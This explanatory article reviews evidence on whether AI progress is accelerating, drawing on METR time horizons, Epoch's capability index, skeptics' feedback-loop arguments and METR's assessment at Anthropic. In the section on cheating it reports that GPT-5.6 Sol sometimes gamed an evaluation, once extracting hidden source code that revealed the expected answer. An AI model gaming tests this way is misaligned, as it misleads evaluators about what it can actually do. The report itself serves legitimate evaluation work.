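# Recent empirical evidence cited against accelerating AI progress

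## What "acceleration" means and how AI progress is measured

Acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in the rate at which AI systems improve on a stated measure. These systems are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series, which write text and code, and the agents that developers build from them, which use software tools over many steps to finish a task. Hardly anyone disputes that these systems have improved, but between 2023 and 2026 people disagreed about the pace. Skeptics cited expensive training methods, a limited supply of training text, failures on real work and little visible effect on the economy, and took these as signs that progress was slowing or would soon meet a bottleneck. Others interpreted much the same data as fast growth from a low starting point, or as businesses being slow to adopt what already worked.

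The idea behind the argument is an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. Say a laboratory needs twelve months for one advance, and every advance lets AI do enough of the research to make the laboratory's researchers one and a half times as fast. The next advance of the same size takes eight months, and the one after that a little over five. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, refers in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* to economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Progress keeps speeding up only if the help from AI grows faster than the advances get harder, and nothing else, such as computing power for experiments, runs short. So steady progress today doesn't rule out an explosion later, and a burst of progress from some other cause,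 such as a new training method, doesn't show that one has begun.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI's limits often conflate three claims: that AI's level is low, that its progress is slowing, and that its progress is not speeding up. Each needs different evidence. One measurement can show that the level is low, but showing that progress is slowing takes at least three on the same scale, because it requires comparing the rate of progress in two periods. The claim that progress is not speeding up is the most modest, since it holds both for a technology that stands still and for one that triples every year.

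In a hypothetical example, a company gives an AI agent the same kind of office project each year, and clients accept 0.5% of its projects in the first year, then 1.5%, 4.5% and 13.5%. In the fourth year the agent still fails on more than 86% of projects, which is too many for it to replace the company's staff. Its success rate has also grown 27-fold in three years. But because the rate tripled each year, progress has not accelerated when growth is measured in multiples.

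### Where the gains come from

Developers turn computation into capability in three main ways. The first is pre-training, the initial stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how wrong each prediction was. More computation at this stage lets developers train a larger model, use more text, or both.

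In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to whether the result was good. This works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

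Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, which grows when it reasons for longer. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. The same model can score higher on a test with a larger inference budget, so a score reflects both the model and the budget it was given.

These routes are hard to tell apart in the record. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the written reasoning itself all arrived within the same few months. Better algorithms also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which is how *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress.

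### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it becomes less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. The score rose to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later, after which AI companies stopped reporting their results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot get much above 93%. Scores flattened mostly because they were near this ceiling, so the flattening is little evidence about whether the models stopped improving.

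Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method is item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As C rises past D the score climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and α governs how steeply it climbs.

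A fitting program sets the difficulties by searching for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. This works because the benchmarks overlap in the models tested on them. Suppose model A has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3. If B scores higher than A on benchmark 2, the program places B above A. If B then does badly on benchmark 3, that benchmark must be hard, and the program can estimate how A would have done on it. The estimates depend heavily on this overlap. The version that Ho and colleagues published used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

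Depending on a benchmark's slope, the same increase in score can represent a much smaller advance on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 points. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

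Epoch AI sets the index's scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values relative to them. The fit does not use release dates or training computation, so when the index rises in a straight line over time, that trend was not built in by assumption.

The fit assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. The fit predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding coding benchmarks to the index would presumably favor models that are good at coding. The index also shares any flaws of the benchmarks it combines, including their differences from ordinary work.

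Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect an acceleration. They generated artificial scores in which the growth of capability suddenly doubled, and under moderate noise the method detected the change within two to three months. In artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence, which seems right given that error rate.

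### METR's time horizon

METR measures each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, rather than by a difficulty inferred from AI scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (three seconds) to speeding up a program for testing financial trades (eight hours). They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they had no usable human time, they estimated one.

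AI agents then attempt every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's human time, and h and β are numbers that the fit has to find. The value h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through an even chance. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.8, with natural logarithms. The curve then gives the agent about a 75% chance on a fifteen-minute task and about 25% on a four-hour one. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which is considerably shorter.

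A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

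The people whose times set the human baseline are also new to the work. In an experiment with METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, and that the AI's performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a newcomer's work than to two hours of an insider's. Horizons also differ by type of work. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

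Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks that month, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. Estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. In a March note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's results but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit some stray failures on easy tasks.

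The trend in time horizons across models is more robust than any single model's estimate, because a task that is unusually easy or hard for AI tends to shift all the estimates together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's enlarged task suite by itself shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

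By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presented a new round of measurements. According to Newsroom America, the new round added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

### Choosing a scale

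METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount, so a straight line means exponential growth. A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)), and one that doubles every 105 days grows about 11-fold (2^(365/105)). Over two years, the slower rate would turn a one-hour horizon into about 11 hours, and the faster rate would turn it into about 124 hours.

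Going from 3.3-fold to 11-fold growth a year more than triples the annual growth factor, but only about doubles the number of doublings per year. Both descriptions are accurate, so a writer can choose the one that makes the change look larger or smaller. Whether progress is "accelerating" also depends on the scale. Under steady exponential growth, the horizon gains more hours each year than the year before, so progress measured in hours is always accelerating, while on a logarithmic axis the line stays straight. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before testing for acceleration, which is a stricter standard because the doubling time itself has to shrink.

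Percentage scores have a different problem because they bunch up near 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that an early GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 140 to 150 ECI points lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. By the same formula, an equal rise from 160 to 170 lifts it only from about 96% to about 99%.

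The example of the invented office agent shows how much this matters. In an added fifth year, the agent completes 27% of its projects. The last column of the table uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Both the ECI formula and METR's curve are based on this scale.

| Year | Projects completed | Gain in percentage points | Multiple of the year before | Gain in log-odds |
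|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 27.0% | 13.5 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

The fifth year shows the largest gain so far in percentage points, but the smallest in multiples and log-odds. A skeptic and an enthusiast could therefore use accurate charts of the same five numbers to support opposite conclusions about whether progress had slowed. Percentage points probably matter most to the company that pays for the projects, because they track how much work gets done. But they are misleading near the top of the scale, where a move from 90% to 99% adds only nine points and removes nine-tenths of the failures.

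The ECI gives everyone a common unit, but this only partly settles the matter. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A series of models that rises in a straight line on the ECI would therefore curve upward on a chart of time horizons in hours. The equal spacing of ECI points also comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Another curve could rank the models in much the same order but space them differently, and no independent fact about capability determines which spacing is correct.

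*How to game the METR plot* includes a stronger objection, that METR's exponential trend is close to a tautology because, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically extend the straight line. This is partly right. The curve turns modest gains in the share of tasks solved into multiples of the horizon, so the chart's exponential shape depends a good deal on the method of measurement. But a straight line over time also requires those gains to arrive at an even pace, which the fit does not ensure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the calculation does not use release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

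Their own criticism is narrower and harder to answer. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was not much harder for these systems than a 5-minute one. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart.

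When a model crosses the flat stretch, a small gain in ability looks like a large one, which could be mistaken for acceleration. Yet when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's original trend line. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of relative ability than of the minutes on its axis.

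## The skeptics' case

Most skeptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI has improved quickly. They doubt that the improvement feeds on itself. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers need exponentially growing inputs, mainly computing power and money, to keep progress at a steady pace.
2. Each further gain costs more than the last, because researchers find the easier ideas first.
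3. Gains on benchmarks carry over only partly to real work.
4. The wider economy shows little effect from AI so far.
5. Measured progress shows no rise in its rate.

They conclude that no self-reinforcing loop is visible, and that whatever loop exists is too weak to cause an explosion.

Rising costs are the strongest of these premises, because a feedback loop can accelerate progress only if its gains grow faster than the costs. AI's failures at real work and its small visible effect on the economy are evidence that its capabilities are low or that businesses are adopting it slowly, but a loop inside a few laboratories could accelerate for some time before it affected national statistics. Steady progress is also ambiguous, since AI may be helping a great deal with research that is getting harder just as fast.

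The worry that AI progress requires ever-larger inputs is older than today's models. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrated it with computer chess, where exponential improvement in the inputs brought only linear improvement in play. Designing better machines might follow the same pattern. The dispute is about how a machine's rate of improvement depends on its intelligence, I. If the rate is proportional to the logarithm of I, so that dI/dt = k log I, then I grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. If the rate is proportional to I, growth is exponential, and if it is proportional to I², the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date.

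### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the skeptics' case. Naam, a futurist and novelist who forecast the solar power boom early, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But he argues that even fully automated AI research would not lead to runaway progress, because the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

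The loop sustains itself only if the speed-up from each advance at least matches the added difficulty of the next. Suppose again that each advance lets a laboratory do research 1.5 times as fast, but that each now takes twice as much research as the one before. The wait between advances then grows from 12 months to 16, and then to about 21. AI is helping, because without it the wait would have grown to 24 months and then 48, but progress is still slowing.

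One simple measure of the loop's strength is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the added difficulty. It equals 1 at break-even and about 0.58 in the example. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak would have a value between 0.1 and 0.2. At those values, if the next advance took twice as much research, the last one would have made the researchers only 7% to 15% faster. Naam's figure comes from a fuller economic model, so these percentages only illustrate the size of the gap he describes.

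Progress can continue despite a weak loop, because the laboratory can also add computers and staff. In the example, it would keep to its 12-month pace by increasing those inputs by a third each round. That is exponential growth, which is the source of the premise about exponential inputs, and money, chips or electricity may eventually run short. Developers can answer that rising costs are tolerable while revenue rises as fast. That is true, but the pace then depends on customers as well as on research.

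Other economists have also tried to model the strength of the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, works through simple models of AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have estimated another model. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion is close to Naam's even though they reject his premise that progress shows no acceleration, so the skeptics' case can hold even if the pace has risen.

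Even a loop that passes break-even need not produce a vertical takeoff. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the outcome depends heavily on a neglected quantity, the generation time, which is how long it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes a third less time than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 36 months, and the capability curve approaches vertical. If every generation takes at least six months, that can't happen. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if generations at a fixed interval doubled capability, then tripled it, then quadrupled it. Ord's result counts against the most extreme scenario, but it gives no reason to expect that progress won't speed up.

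Naam hedges his conclusion. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same, and he asks for better data.

### Whether the choice of axes decides the answer

Arguments about diminishing returns usually rest on curves fitted to capability scores plotted against computing power or money. Analysts use these curves to estimate how much more computing power or money it would take to raise the score by another point. Naam uses the ECI to convert scores into METR time horizons and to compare measured progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI self-improvement.

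Critics object that this choice of scale predetermines the answer. Suppose a model gains 10 ECI points whenever its developer quadruples spending. Each point then costs about 15% more than the one before, so returns appear to diminish. But METR's time horizon doubles roughly every 5 points, so the same 10 points quadruple it. Measured in hours, the horizon grows in proportion to spending, and returns don't diminish. The chess example has the same weakness. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

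In a LessWrong discussion of *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, one critic went further and argued that the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving, because test designers choose questions that models can't yet answer and every gain on a fixed test leaves less room for the next. The reply was that the curves become symmetrical and about equally wide on a logarithmic scale of computing power, which makes the logarithm the simplest description. That is a reasonable defense of the scale used for computing power, but it doesn't settle how much progress a point on the test represents.

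The objection is a good reason to distrust a chart of scores against dollars, but a weaker reason to distrust the claim that the loop falls short. That claim rests on an estimate of the loop's strength, which depends on how much research an advance takes and how much it speeds up later research. Researchers can measure both in months or money. The unit of capability only links the two, and it cancels out if both halves of the calculation use the same unit. The estimate is still hard to make, because companies publish little about how much faster their research has become. By November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam was using OpenAI's and Google's data about their own research tasks.

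### What different skeptics doubt

Some skeptics say that the technology itself is levelling off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022, when he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that making language models larger will not fix their unreliability or their failures on unfamiliar problems. He thinks progress requires combining these models with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic as ordinary computer programs do.

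The latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) supports this view less than it first seems to, because it finds limits to one way of making progress, not to progress itself. A panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, published it in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel thinks that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is running short and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, by Lucy Smith (2026), lists 12 takeaways from the report, the last of which describes the pace since 2021 as unprecedented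 and says that the next five years should be just as surprising if that pace continues. The panel is blunter about the economy, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way" and finding no effect in macroeconomic data.

Naam and Ord expect progress to continue but to become more expensive. Ord has also estimated how steeply the cost of gains from reinforcement learning rises. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests a possible reason, which is that as a laboratory puts more computing power and agents on a problem, more of the effort goes into repetition and friction. Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next harder. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam likewise doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel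 will bring dramatic gains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that the constraint is adoption, because people and organizations need time to rebuild their work around a new tool, however capable it is. Narayanan extended this reasoning to AI laboratories in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart showing how far it had automated its own work. He argued that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating the process that contains it, and that automating the process need not speed up progress.

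Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. By his account, many teams have since roughly reached that point and release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize, stays with people and sets the pace. He concedes that one precedent is no guarantee. AI laboratories may also find adoption unusually easy, because their staff build the tools and can reorganize their work around them without waiting for outside customers.

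### Claims of a wall, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets published similar reports about rival laboratories, and talk spread that AI progress had hit a "wall". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. The following month OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with far higher scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI. The reports were mostly about pre-training, while o3's gains came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the reports could be right about pre-training even though models were still improving.

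The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived talk of a stall. Many users were disappointed, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". But GPT-5's time horizon was in line with METR's trend, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as a year of rapid improvement in which models outpaced the tests meant to measure them. Users were probably disappointed partly because OpenAI had released several reasoning models since GPT-4, so they compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023.

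Opinion shifted again in early 2026, as agents became useful enough to win a wider market. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic running thousands of agents at once and their employees rapidly revising their expectations. Around the same time, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's chart and predicted that the trend would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the next model exceeded the forecast. The essay compares this with the World Energy Outlook, which year after year expected solar power's growth to flatten. Every exponential trend eventually slows, but its past shape is a poor guide to when. This is a good argument against confident forecasts of an imminent plateau, but it doesn't show that the slowdown is far off.

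Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where software can check the answers.

### Mathematics as a test

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

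A benchmark score can overstate ability if the answers leak into the training data or if developers train for that kind of question. Neither can explain success on problems that nobody had solved. According to Patel, as quoted by Noah Smith, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours in the fall of 2026.

Anyone who said in August 2025 that AI had levelled off was therefore far wrong about mathematics. Two narrower claims are still tenable. The first is that pre-training alone yields less than it used to, which is compatible with large gains from other methods. Marcus has moved towards this view. He argued in July 2025 that recent models had improved because they used code interpreters and other symbolic tools, as he had long recommended. The second is that progress is much slower where nobody can check an answer quickly. Mathematics is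 close to the best case for reinforcement learning, so success there is little evidence of progress in managing a project or choosing a research direction.

Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, because software can also check the result of an experiment. Narayanan would presumably reply that checkable experiments are only part of the job. The dispute depends more on how much of AI research is checkable than on further mathematical results.

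The mathematics results don't refute the claim that progress is growing more expensive, because they don't measure what each gain cost. They also don't refute the claim that adoption is the constraint, since proving a theorem doesn't require a company to reorganize. Two FrontierMath scores are too few to show acceleration. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The skeptics whose positions have held up best mostly concede the direction.

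Naam already expects very rapid progress, so another spectacular result can't refute his view. Evidence against it would have to show progress speeding up by more than the growth in computing power, money and staff can explain.

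## The case that progress has sped up

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI progress had sped up, contrary to one of the skeptics' premises. Epoch AI found a speedup in public test scores that began when reasoning models arrived in 2024. METR found another at Anthropic, starting in late 2025, and thinks AI's help with research now accounts for most of it. METR's finding is more directly relevant to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but outsiders can check far less of it.

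### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. Two were its own ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. It built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The slowest curve was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another candidate used one straight line for reasoning models and a separate one for all other models.

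A flexible curve can match past results closely just by fitting their noise, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured their errors in predicting the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added the next result, refitted the curves, and repeated the test through the rest of the data.

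On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for a speed-up predicted later models better than a single straight line did. The pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusion using four ways of preparing the data, one of which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

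The result doesn't show that the pace is still rising. Two straight lines describe a single change of speed, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep increasing the speed. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate, so the data are consistent with either a single change or continued acceleration. Epoch AI also separated reasoning models from the rest with hindsight, and a forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to fit a second trend line. The three measures are not fully independent, because the ECI probably includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index.

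WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line predicted later scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

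If the first explanation is right, progress sped up mainly where developers directed their training. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### What time horizons can still show

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, so the record as a whole gave little sign of acceleration at that point. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points.

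Newer models and the enlarged task suite made the faster trend clearer. The 131-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026 equals about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. By these figures, the number of doublings per year rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9.

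The latest readings add surprisingly little to this, because they are so imprecise.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

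The top of each interval is 6 to 13 times the bottom, a gap of roughly three doublings, or a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. The central estimate rose 2.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken literally, that would imply a doubling every two months, but METR made the first estimate with its older, smaller task suite, and the two intervals overlap so much that the true change could have been much smaller or larger.

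Even so, the readings surprised people who follow them closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, though, because the task suite is nearly saturated.

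Saturation widens the intervals because few tasks are hard enough to tell the best models apart. Suppose the enlarged suite's 31 longest tasks all took eight hours, and the success curve had a slope of 0.8, as in the earlier example. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 20 of them on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 23. Luck alone can easily produce a difference of three tasks, which is why METR warns about readings above 16 hours. Longer tasks would separate the models better, but METR would have to pay professionals for days of work to time each one.

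Estimates can also depend on how METR scores cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task, in one case by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours, a 24-fold difference that exceeds a year's growth even on the fastest of these trends.

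METR's assessments of the strongest models came to depend partly on information from their developer, Anthropic. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic supported this. METR (2026) called the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based that view mainly on one task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

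The November round by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models do such work poorly, but a first set of scores can't show how fast they are improving.

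### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic's internal records gave a better view of 2026 because they included models the public had never seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which model use is sold.

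METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. One record METR found useful was the date when most Anthropic employees could start using each model. With those dates, METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

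In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. If one doubling of time horizons takes roughly 5 points, as on Epoch AI's ECI, time horizons would have gone from doubling about three times a year to about six. This conversion is only illustrative, because AECI points may not be equivalent to ECI points.

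The stated interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models for the fit. When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Those assumptions affect the spacing of points on the scale, and they matter most for the newest models, which score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

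When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the rivals' scores presumably inflate the earlier trend, and 1.4 is too low. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so a comparison with its own past may exaggerate the change.

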